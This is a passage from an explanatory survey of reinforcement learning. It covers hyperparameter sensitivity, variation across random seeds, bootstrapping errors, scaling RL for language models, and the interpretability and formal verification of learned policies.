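The score measures how far each value of a hyperparameter moves up or down the ranking when the conditions change. Suppose batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 rank first, second and third in one game and in the opposite order in another. They move by two, zero and two places. Dividing each move by the largest possible move, two, gives 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. A score of 0 would mean that the order stayed the same, so the best value needed no retuning.

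Rankings mostly carried over between the two agents, with all scores below 0.5. This is not very surprising, since both agents are forms of Q-learning. Rankings mostly did not carry over between the two amounts of data. One of the settings that most needed retuning was a tiny constant in the optimiser, which is used mainly to avoid numerical problems and which few people would think to tune. Rankings differed most between games. For instance, the order of the batch sizes in Kangaroo could be the reverse of that in Gopher.

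People often tune an agent on three to five games and then use the same settings on the full set. Going by these results, the outcome depends heavily on which games they pick.

Hyperparameters can also affect how well a trained policy copes with a change in its environment. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, trained 9,600 agents on four robot tasks in one of two physics simulators and tested them in the other. They tried 100 settings of each of four algorithms for every task and transfer direction, with three seeds per setting. For PPO, the learning rate had the strongest influence on the drop in return between simulators. Higher learning rates went with smaller drops, while larger discount factors and wider clipping ranges went with larger drops. A2C, a simpler on-policy method, was the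 least sensitive of the four algorithms.

A small drop doesn't necessarily mean a good policy, however. An agent that scores 100 in both simulators has no drop, but it is far worse than one that falls from 3,000 to 2,000. Each agent trained for only 100,000 steps, so the agents may have learned little under some of the settings with small drops.

### Good settings or lucky seeds?

Anyone who tunes an agent has to compare settings using noisy runs. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and scores from repeated runs of each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If each setting is run once, the highest score will typically be about 19 points above the true average. That gap is due entirely to luck, and on average it disappears when the same setting is run with a new seed.

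Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that tuned settings can perform much worse on new seeds. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, and the score is the number of steps it needs, up to 500. An automatic tuning tool chose settings for PPO that needed 71 steps on the seed used for tuning. With new seeds, the same settings needed 341 steps on average. If a paper reported the first number for its own method and the second for a rival, it could show an almost fivefold advantage even if both methods were the same algorithm with the same settings.

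Testing each setting on three seeds instead of one helped a simple random search: the chosen settings needed 99 steps on new seeds instead of 137. The automatic tool did no better with three seeds (381 steps), and testing on more than three often made results worse. These averages are rough because outcomes varied widely between tuning runs. Reporting scores only from seeds not used for tuning is a more dependable precaution, but few papers say which seeds they used.

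The same study shows that tuning is hard to avoid. Eimer and colleagues varied one hyperparameter at a time for PPO, DQN and SAC on several tasks, for a total of 126 cases. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 cases, and the median performance dropped by less than 20% in only 13. PPO's clipping range, which people rarely tune, could determine whether a simulated four-legged robot learned its task.

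### A hundred runs that differ only in their seed

Even with the same hyperparameters, two runs with different seeds can end very differently. The seed determines the network's initial weights, the random actions and often the starting positions, and small early differences affect what data the agent collects. Tabular Q-learning also depends on chance, but under the conditions of its convergence theorem, all runs eventually reach the same values. PPO has no comparable guarantee that two runs will agree.

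In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. In a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum and balance it, 30% of the PPO runs failed.

The usual practice of reporting an average with a confidence interval can hide such failures. Suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score 0. The average is 560, with a 95% confidence interval of about 488 to 632, but no run scored near that range. The interval shows how precisely the average has been measured, so it narrows as the number of runs grows. With 10,000 runs it would be about 553 to 567, although three runs in ten would still fail.

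Other common summaries are little better here. The standard deviation is 367, so the range within one standard deviation of the average is 193 to 927, which leaves out the failed runs. The interquartile mean, 720, discards the lowest quarter of the runs and therefore most of the failures. The standard deviation works best when scores follow a bell curve, but in the experiments they roughly did so in only about a third of cases.

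An experiment with few random seeds may show no failures even when failures are common. If 30% of runs fail, every run will succeed in about one in six experiments with five seeds, and in about one in three experiments with three seeds.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a percentage of the range of possible scores. In the made-up example, where scores can range from 0 to 1,000, this spread is 80%. They then compared four algorithms, again with 100 runs per task. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 plan a few steps ahead with a learned model and use a value estimate for what comes after that.

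| Algorithm | Steps per run | Median score | Spread over the whole run | Spread over the last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 1 million | 26% | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 40% | 12% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 41% | 18% | 17% |

The median scores are averages over 48 tasks. The spreads cover only the 21 tasks in which every algorithm's better runs reached a moderate score, because when all 100 runs fail, their scores barely differ. For PPO and SAC, the spread was larger at the end of training than over the whole run, so slow starts in some runs were not its only cause. Even TD-MPC varied more than the ordinary supervised networks that Tanaka and Mahmood trained for comparison, whose spread never exceeded 5%. In 17 of the 48 tasks, even TD-MPC's better runs stayed below a fifth of the maximum score.

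Some comparisons are reliable even when the spread is large. On five Atari games, the spread over the whole run averaged 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow, on a scale set separately for each game. But Rainbow's 5th-percentile runs averaged 49% on that scale, compared with 28% for DQN's 95th-percentile runs. A researcher with one run of each would probably have picked the better agent, but establishing a difference of a few points between two similar agents would take many more runs.

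## What causes the sensitivity, and can it be removed?

Four features of deep reinforcement learning could explain why it is so sensitive to hyperparameters. The training targets change as the network learns, the data depend on the current policy, rewards differ in size between tasks, and networks can lose the ability to learn during training. Experiments that remove some of these features show that no single one fully explains the sensitivity. Some designs are much less sensitive than others, but usually only on certain tasks.

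### How small changes can have large effects

In supervised learning, a learning rate that is a little too low mostly just slows training. With bootstrapping, a small change in a setting can determine whether the values settle or diverge. In the two-state example with values w and 2w, w grew when the agent bootstrapped after six steps and shrank when it bootstrapped after seven.

Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning*, blame a shortcut in most methods, which treat the target as a constant when computing the gradient even though it depends on the same weights as the prediction. The shortcut speeds up learning but can cause divergence. In the two-state example, it multiplies w by 1.08 at every update, while the full gradient would multiply w by 0.936 and bring it to the correct value of zero. When transitions are random, however, the plain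 full gradient leads to wrong values. Gradient TD methods correct for this, but few people use them.

Bootstrapping also lets errors add up. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) assumes that each bootstrap adds an error of at most ε, so a task of T steps can accumulate Tε. *HIQL* (2023) shortens the chain of bootstraps with two levels: one picks subgoals c steps apart, and the other learns to reach them. If both levels are equally accurate, the bound falls to (T/c + c)ε. For 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000ε with ordinary bootstrapping, 205ε with c = 5, 65ε with c = 25 and 70ε with c = 50. HIQL's tests fit this pattern. It did best with subgoals 25 to 50 steps apart and reasonably well outside that range, except at 5 or below. The bound ignores function approximation and sampling error, so the match may be partly luck. The design also adds a hyperparameter, c, though it needs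 only fairly rough tuning.

Small differences can also grow because the agent learns from data it collects itself. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a rare reward in each of its first 100 episodes, then settles into a routine and stops exploring. It will find the reward in 63% of runs. If a different hyperparameter setting halves the chance per episode, it will find the reward in only 39%. Scores also vary widely between seeds, because each run either finds the reward or misses it.

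If a table starts at zero, making all rewards 100 times larger makes every entry 100 times larger, and the same learning rate still works. Most deep agents, however, use an optimiser such as Adam, which keeps the size of each step roughly constant whatever the size of the gradient, so a weight that has to reach 100 instead of 1 needs about 100 times as many steps. Reward size also changes how much other terms in the objective matter. A small bonus for random behaviour might influence an agent when rewards are 0.1 but would have almost no effect when they are 100.

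*Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) reports that two offline methods, XQL and MXQL, often need a different temperature for each dataset. The temperature controls how strongly the methods respond to differences in value. The paper proposes estimating it by quantile regression, so that one set of hyperparameters can be used for every dataset.

A network can also lose its ability to learn (loss of plasticity). If a large update raises a ReLU unit's threshold so far that its output is zero for every input, its gradient is also zero and the unit stops learning. A network fitting one fixed set of labels may still have enough other units to do so. In reinforcement learning the targets keep changing, so a network that fitted the early targets may be unable to fit later ones. A high learning rate or many updates on little data can make this worse.

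It is unclear how much of the sensitivity comes from inactive units. Bu and colleagues' runs on HalfCheetah never diverged, even when more than three quarters of the critic's units were inactive. Agents can also improve after pruning removes most of their weights.

### Four methods, one set of recordings

Training on fixed recordings doesn't remove most of the sensitivity, which suggests that changing data is not the main cause. Omi and colleagues found large differences between settings on fixed datasets. *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) used fixed data to compare methods that bootstrap with methods that don't. Its agents learn from recordings without rewards and must then reach any goal on request. The tasks come from the *OGBench* benchmark (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024). In the tasks used, a four-legged robot walks through a medium or large maze, and a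 robot arm moves a cube or rearranges a scene.

The study covers four methods:

- GCIQL bootstraps a Q-value for each combination of state, action and goal.
- GCIVL bootstraps a value for each combination of state and goal.
- QRL learns a distance between states. It pushes random pairs of states as far apart as it can, but no recorded step may cover a distance of more than 1. In the corridor, s1 and s3 would end up exactly 2 apart, because two steps connect them.
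- CRL learns to distinguish the goals that the robot reached later in the same recording from other goals.

QRL and CRL do not bootstrap. All four methods then train a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by e^(αA), where A is the method's estimate of the action's advantage and α is a temperature. With α = 3, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 20 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. With α = 10, it would count about 22,000 times as much, but the study caps the weights at 100.

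Töpperwien and colleagues tried 64 combinations of learning rate (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²) and temperature (0 to 30), with five seeds each. The table shows the success rate of each method's best combination, followed in brackets by the share of combinations that reached at least 90% of that rate.

| Task | GCIQL | GCIVL | QRL | CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 70% (3%) | 74% (3%) | 84% (59%) | 83% (66%) |
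| Large maze | 24% (14%) | 17% (2%) | 55% (23%) | 54% (17%) |
| Cube | 77% (28%) | 91% (56%) | 18% (2%) | 28% (8%) |
| Scene | 87% (47%) | 73% (41%) | 22% (8%) | 19% (3%) |

On the medium maze, only 2 of the 64 combinations came close to the best result for each bootstrapped method, compared with 38 for QRL and 42 for CRL. With the robot arm, the bootstrapped methods had higher success rates and a wider range of good settings. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that QRL's training is severely unstable in robotic manipulation and concludes that bootstrapping is necessary there.

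Two diagnostics help explain the reversal. The first is how often a method gives a recorded step a higher advantage for a goal the robot later reached than for a random goal. In the scene task, QRL did so 58% of the time and GCIQL only 41%, which is worse than chance, yet GCIQL's best success rate was four times QRL's. The second is how often a recorded step made progress toward a goal that was later reached. About two thirds of steps in the mazes brought the robot closer, but only 26 to 31% of steps in the arm tasks brought the object closer, because the arm has to reach and grasp it first. A good estimate of distance may therefore be little help in identifying which actions matter.

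The other diagnostic measures how evenly the imitation weights are spread across steps. On the medium maze, 5% of the steps carried about half of the total weight for GCIQL, but only 11% of it for QRL. CRL got much higher returns when its weights were more concentrated (returns had a correlation of −0.86 with evenness), while concentration made almost no difference for GCIQL. Concentrating the weight on a few steps probably helps only if they are the right steps to imitate.

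The study trained its agents in four phases, and every combination restarted each later phase from the best agent of the previous one. The table therefore mostly shows how settings affect further training of a good agent. In a check without restarts on the medium maze, QRL was still less sensitive than GCIQL. QRL's advantage depended on the imitation step. With a different way of obtaining the policy, which required adding another model to QRL, its share of good combinations on the medium maze fell from 59% to 2%.

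So whether a method bootstraps does not fully determine how sensitive it is. The study leaves out HIQL, whose two-level policy does not fit the shared imitation step. It covers only four tasks and two hyperparameters, and its agents never collect their own data. Agents that do could suffer more from a bad setting, because a poor policy also gathers poor data.

### DreamerV3: one configuration for more than 150 tasks

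DreamerV3 has 41 hyperparameters, but *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in Nature in 2025) uses the same values for all its benchmarks. The benchmarks include 2D and 3D worlds, camera images and joint sensors, and discrete and continuous actions. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports a total of more than 150 tasks.

Several of DreamerV3's techniques address the causes above. To cope with different scales, it compresses its observations with the function sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|), which turns 1, 100 and 10,000 into about 0.7, 4.6 and 9.2. It also divides returns by the range between high and low returns. It limits the size of each update relative to the weights, and it mixes a 1% share of a uniform distribution into its predicted probabilities so that none reaches zero. In the study by Adkins and colleagues, similar normalisations did not clearly make PPO less sensitive,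 so these techniques may only work together.

A configuration that works everywhere can still be far from the best for a particular task. On Atari, DreamerV3 scored far above the human player in Boxing but far below in Seaquest. In Minecraft, it was the first agent to collect diamonds without human guidance, but *TransDreamerV3* notes that it succeeds only occasionally. Calculating DreamerV3's sensitivity would also require tuning it separately for each task and measuring the improvement.

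*Flying on Imagination* (2026), a later test on simulated drones, had a more encouraging result. It varied four hyperparameters of a DreamerV3-style model, whose quality depended far more on these and other training choices than on the environment. The same configuration could serve all the environments, so someone had to find good settings only once. However, the environments were all versions of one navigation problem, and people who apply DreamerV3 to a new field may still tune it, as *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) did.

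### Leaving the tuning to a program

Automatic tuning doesn't remove the sensitivity, but it saves people the work of searching. Tuners commonly test many settings briefly and continue only with the best. For example, a tuner might start with 81 settings, then keep the best third and triple the length of training after each round, until one setting remains. If training restarts each round, the five rounds take as much training as 405 of the shortest runs, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 settings to full length.

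Someone must also choose the tuner's own settings: the ranges to search, the number of candidates, the length of the shortest run, the fraction to keep and the number of seeds. The length of the shortest run is an especially risky choice. AIhub's *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model based reinforcement learning* (2021) describes experiments in which the rankings after short and long training were weakly or even negatively correlated in most environments. If the rankings were unrelated, the best setting in the example would have a one-in-three chance of surviving the first round.

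The best settings can also change during training. *RL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, by Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues, showed that adjusting settings during a run can improve performance. In the study by Töpperwien and colleagues, the seven best combinations on the large maze overlapped from one phase to the next no more than expected by chance. A tuner that changes settings during a run could take advantage of this, but it would have more choices to search through.

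For these reasons, Eimer's *Hyperparameters in RL and How to Tune Them* recommends that researchers report the tuner's settings, seeds and budget. It also concludes that modern tuners beat a simple grid search even on small budgets. Such searches still take a lot of compute. Töpperwien and colleagues used roughly 10,000 GPU-hours on experiments that varied only two hyperparameters.

Trying bad hyperparameter settings on a real robot or in a factory can be dangerous. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* proposes learning a model of the environment from old logs, simulating the agent's learning in that model and using the settings that perform best. This avoids risky trials, but the method may select poor settings if the model is wrong about states that the logs don't cover.

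### Language models: no table, no bootstrapping

Reinforcement learning for language models often avoids two of the suspected causes. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^70,000 possible responses of 14,000 tokens, far too many to list in a table. For mathematics, a checker can reward a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1, so the reward scale is the same for every problem.

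Many recipes follow GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value network. GRPO generates several responses to each problem and calculates each response's advantage, without bootstrapping, by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's own. If correct responses receive a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1, and 4 of 16 are correct, the average is −0.5, so the correct responses have an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5. GRPO then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

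Settings still matter, and a team can rarely afford to try many of them at full scale. DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which choices matter and whether small runs can predict large ones. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and fitted this curve to its success rate on problems held out from training:

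R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing time and R₀ is the initial success rate. A is the curve's ceiling, C_mid is the computing time needed for half of the total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. A setting can therefore change the final level by changing A, or only the speed by changing C_mid or B.

Their final recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques. The table gives the fitted curves for ScaleRL and three variants.

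| Run | Ceiling A | GPU-hours to half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer responses slow learning but raise final performance, so a team that compared settings after 2,000 GPU-hours would probably choose batches that are too small and responses that are too short.

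Khatri and colleagues changed one choice at a time in a simpler recipe and found that the loss function and numerical precision both had a large effect on the ceiling. Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Loss averaging and advantage normalisation mainly affected speed. But these runs generally lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours, by which time ScaleRL itself has made around 70% of its gain, so the ceilings are partly extrapolations.

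In ScaleRL, reverting any single component to the old choice left the ceiling within about 0.02 and mostly changed the speed. This was true even of the loss function and the precision, which had mattered so much before. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) suggests that, in general, data, answer checking and architecture can move the ceiling, while loss design and precision mainly affect efficiency. This pattern fits the ScaleRL results but not those from the simpler recipe.

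Precision matters because one program generates the responses and another trains the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. PPO-style losses depend on the ratio of the new probability to the old. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, ignores a token in a good response once its ratio passes a threshold, and changing that threshold changed DAPO's performance ceiling. CISPO, the loss in ScaleRL, caps the ratio but still uses the token for training, and thresholds of 4, 5 and 8 gave nearly the same results. A third loss, GSPO, was also insensitive to its threshold once the order of magnitude was right, but some of its runs collapsed midway.

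### How well do small runs predict large ones?

Khatri and colleagues fitted ScaleRL's curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the larger batch size and correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. For Scout, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict performance up to 45,000. The error in the curve's ceiling is probably about 0.02, judging from three repeated runs of the 8-billion-weight model.

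The longest prediction covers only the flattest part of the curve. The fitted formula implies that the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The prediction still wasn't trivial, because a power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0 instead of 0.645.

The method also works only for runs that remain stable. The simpler recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its responses were being cut off for length. In ScaleRL, this share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training.

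The ceiling may not be visible in runs with less computing time. Most runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covered only the early part of the curve. In that part of the curve, the model's loss before reinforcement learning, a measure of how well it predicts text, strongly predicted its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such predictions varies with the training data and the domain tested. They trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse, which a curve fitted to mathematics scores could not have predicted.

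### Is the sensitivity inherent?

Much of the sensitivity seems to come from particular designs. On the medium maze, the share of good settings ranged from 3% to 66% across methods that used the same recordings and trained the policy the same way. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO made a troublesome threshold almost irrelevant. But QRL, which was robust in the maze, failed at nearly every setting with the cube, and no method in these studies was robust on every kind of task. Tabular methods can also be sensitive, as Q-learning's 1/t learning rate showed, though in that case the theory identifies the bad schedule in advance.

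Measured scaling laws might partly fill that gap for deep agents. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in the amount of computation. An agent trained using these laws, with 10¹⁹ operations, scored 54.0% on Craftax, the survival game in which PQN had reached 16% after a billion steps. The large run still needed the right learning rate, but small runs were enough to estimate it.

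## Is a table easier to understand and check than a network?

Researchers often call tables interpretable and networks black boxes, but "interpretable" has at least three meanings. It can mean that a person can work out which action a policy takes in a given state, or that a person can explain why the policy takes that action. It can also mean that a computer can prove something about the policy, for example that a robot following it will fall down the stairs in fewer than 1% of attempts. A policy can be easy to interpret in one of these senses and hard to interpret in the others.

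### Reading a table

Suppose the floor of the three-square corridor is now so slippery that one move in five carries the agent in the opposite direction. The bottom exit still gives a reward of 1. The top exit still gives 0, but it now leads to a dangerous staircase. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values of the best policy are:

| State | Up | Down | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| s2 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
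| s3 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.18 |

A reader can see at a glance that "down" is the best action in every state. Its margin over "up" is the suboptimality gap, which is the average return lost by choosing "up" once.

Reading every row is no longer possible when the table is large. At one row per second, a million rows take more than 11 days, and the ten billion rows of the company with ten warehouses would take 317 years. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) states that even experts in the field cannot understand tables with millions of rows, because of their size and lack of structure. The tool it presents turns such tables into decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "is the robot at the top edge?", whose answers lead to an action.

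In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each time it moves, there is a 10% chance that it slides south instead. The optimal policy takes up dozens of rows in a table. An older version of the tool represents it exactly with a tree of 33 nodes, each a question or an action. Leaving out decisions that don't affect the result, such as those in squares the robot never reaches, cuts this to 21 nodes. If the chance of success may fall by up to 0.001, five nodes are enough. With this smaller tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the far edge, and then down.

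They tested the tool on 38 problems, most of which had between 40,000 and 500,000 states. With no loss allowed, 15 of the trees had at most 15 nodes. With an allowed loss of 0.01, 30 did, and 18 of those had a single node. For one problem, in which processes compete for a shared resource, the older tool produced a tree with 171,373 nodes. The new tree has one node, because almost all of the other decisions made no difference. A full table lists such decisions alongside the few that matter, and a reader cannot tell them apart. Separating them automatically requires a complete model of the problem, which most reinforcement learning agents don't have.

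### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree can also imitate a trained network. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe the procedure:

1. Let the network play, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
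2. Fit a tree that predicts the actions from the states.
3. Let the tree play, and record which action the network would have taken in each state the tree visits.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data so far, and repeat from the third step.

The third step is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in states that the network would never reach. VIPER also weights each state by the difference between the network's best and worst Q-values there. In the original corridor without slipping, these weights would be 0.81 for s1, 0.17 for s2 and 0.19 for s3. A mistake in s1, where the agent can leave by the wrong exit, would count almost five times as much as one in s2.

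How much reward the copy loses depends on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports these average scores for trees with a maximum size of 1,024:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

In HalfCheetah, the tree scored 44% lower than the network. The robot's six motors need continuously varying commands, but each end point of an ordinary tree gives one fixed command, so a tree probably needs a great many end points to move the robot smoothly. In LunarLander, the tree scored higher than the network it was copying. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplifying a policy can work like regularisation, which stops a model from fitting accidental details.

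Trees can also learn directly from rewards. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained trees whose questions have gradual answers, so that gradient descent can adjust them. They then converted these into ordinary yes-or-no trees. The conversion barely changed the score on the cart-pole task (from 500 to 499.5) but sharply lowered it on lunar lander (from 98 to −88). Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the conversion by optimising an ordinary tree from the start, and their results are competitive with those of imitation.

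Kohler and colleagues follow Zachary Lipton in separating the effort of working out one decision from the effort of reading the whole policy. In a balanced tree with 1,024 end points, one decision takes only ten comparisons, but reading the whole policy means going through all 1,023. A small network uses nearly all of its weights in every decision, but it may have only a hundred of them.

They produced about 40,000 small policies by imitation: trees, linear formulas and networks with up to two layers of 16 units. They rewrote each policy as a plain Python program and measured its running time and length as stand-ins for the two kinds of effort. Trees ran faster than networks, but networks could be shorter than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy was best in every game. A small network gave the best compromise between simplicity and score in LunarLander, and a tree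 did in Pong. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state.

### Studies with human readers

Running time is only a rough guide to how well people understand a policy. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a tree, a rule list (a chain of if-then rules) and a network for the cart-pole task, and asked them to predict each policy's action in five states. People finished faster with the tree and the rule list, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. The network had been simplified to use binary weights, and when participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The published results don't include how often the predictions were right.

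A later driving study in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) did measure accuracy. Participants predicted a car's acceleration and lane changes more accurately with a tree than with a network. They also rated the tree as more interpretable.

Recent studies have compared fewer types of policy or asked only for opinions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four Pong policies was most interpretable, but told them they did not have to read the policies carefully. *ReShap* (2026) had 50 people predict a policy's actions in Ms. Pac-Man, but only for a decision tree. The two studies that included a network did not include a lookup table, so their evidence applies to trees and rule lists, which are much more compact than most tables.

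### Why does the agent choose that action?

In the slippery corridor, "up" is worth 0.57 in s2, although it leads towards the staircase. Someone who knows the transition probabilities can explain this value by calculating it as 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.94), which shows that the agent would usually land in s1 and turn round. Q-learning does not store those probabilities, so its table shows which action is better but not why.

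Researchers can sometimes find more of an explanation inside a network than a table contains. The best-studied case is a type of network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A table for a single level with four boxes and 64 open squares would need about 38 million rows and would be useless for the next level. The network learned from rewards alone, without a planning algorithm or a model of the game. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Between moves it keeps 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and each grid has one number for every square of the board.

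Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in these numbers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take the 32 numbers one layer holds for a square and predict whether, and in which direction, the agent will next push a box off it. These probes did much better than probes that received only the board. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the numbers to represent a different plan, and could steer the agent this way.

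Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels hold the plan. In one channel, for example, high numbers mark the squares from which a box will later move right. They identified 59 such path channels and erased the information these channels carried over from earlier steps, which cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To check that the difference was not due to the number of channels, they also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the rate by 41.3%.

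They then worked out from the weights how the network builds its plan. It extends paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another route can take over. When two routes compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. As a test, they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The agent, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, could then solve a 40 by 40 level.

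This explains why the agent usually takes the shorter route. It does so because the two ends of that path meet sooner, not because the network compares route lengths to reduce the penalty of 0.1 per step. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The values in a Q-table would include every step's penalty, but a reader could not see the planned route in a single row.

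Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels and describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered. They found the same mechanisms in four other separately trained networks, but all had the same design, in which each number belongs to a square of the board. Networks without such a layout may be harder to decode.

### Calculating the chance of an accident

If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can calculate exactly how likely a policy is to reach a bad state. In the slippery corridor, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the chances that an agent starting in s1, s2 or s3 ends up on the staircase if it always chooses "down". Then

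x₁ = 0.2 + 0.8x₂

x₂ = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₃

x₃ = 0.2x₂

The solution is 24.7% for s1, 5.9% for s2 and 1.2% for s3, however long the agent takes to leave. The Q-values don't contain these figures, because Q-values also depend on the discount factor. For example, the value of s1 is only 0.56, although the agent reaches the right exit from there 75% of the time.

A learned table can be wrong if the agent has tried some actions only a few times. Suppose the agent has chosen "down" in s2 just once and slipped. With a learning rate of 1, and with every other entry correct, the new entry for "down" is 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.50. This is less than the 0.57 for "up", so the agent now goes up from s2, and its chance of ending up on the staircase from there rises from 5.9% to 50%. The table doesn't show that the 0.50 comes from a single try unless the program also stores the number of visits.

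Model checkers are programs that set up and solve such equations for much larger problems. The equations use only the policy's chosen action in each state, so the policy can be a network or a table. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a PPO network with four layers of 512 units, or roughly 800,000 weights, that decides how to maintain three bridges for 20 years. The program starts in the initial state, gets the network's action, and adds every state that could come next. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.

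The whole problem has 156,579 states. Calculating the chance that a bridge fails under the network's policy took 51 seconds and required 27,856 states, and the result was 3.55%. The best possible policy has a failure probability of zero, so a planner with the same model could have found a better policy than the network learned. The deterioration rates in this example are partly invented, so the figures are weak evidence about real bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses the same tool for medical decisions.

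Repeating the calculation with altered inputs can also help to explain a policy. Gross gave the network false dates that made every year look like one of the last four, and the chance of failure rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the network chooses less maintenance near year 20 because later failures don't affect its reward. One could run the same experiment on a table by looking up the row for the wrong year.

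### Proofs without a list of states

When a robot has continuous sensor readings, a program cannot check the states one by one. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that the most mature tools check only a single decision. A typical check is whether any sensor readings within a certain range could lead the network to choose "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead.

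Many tools answer this by calculating bounds on the network's outputs. Suppose the score for "forward" is max(0, x), the score for "left" is max(0, x) + 0.15, and the sensor reading x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The score for "left" is always higher. But a tool that bounds the two scores separately gets 0.4 to 0.6 for "forward" and 0.55 to 0.75 for "left". These ranges overlap, so it cannot rule out "forward". If it splits the readings at 0.5 and bounds the scores for each half, the ranges within each half no longer overlap, and the tool can prove that "left" always scores higher.

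In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the size of the network. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks have just 300 hidden units each. Engineers built them to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. Marzari and colleagues report that many tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ more on networks for tasks such as CartPole and LunarLander.

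Finding every input that leads to an unsafe action takes even longer. On another aircraft task, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds, and sampling-based methods reached about the same coverage in less than a second, with errors below 0.1%.

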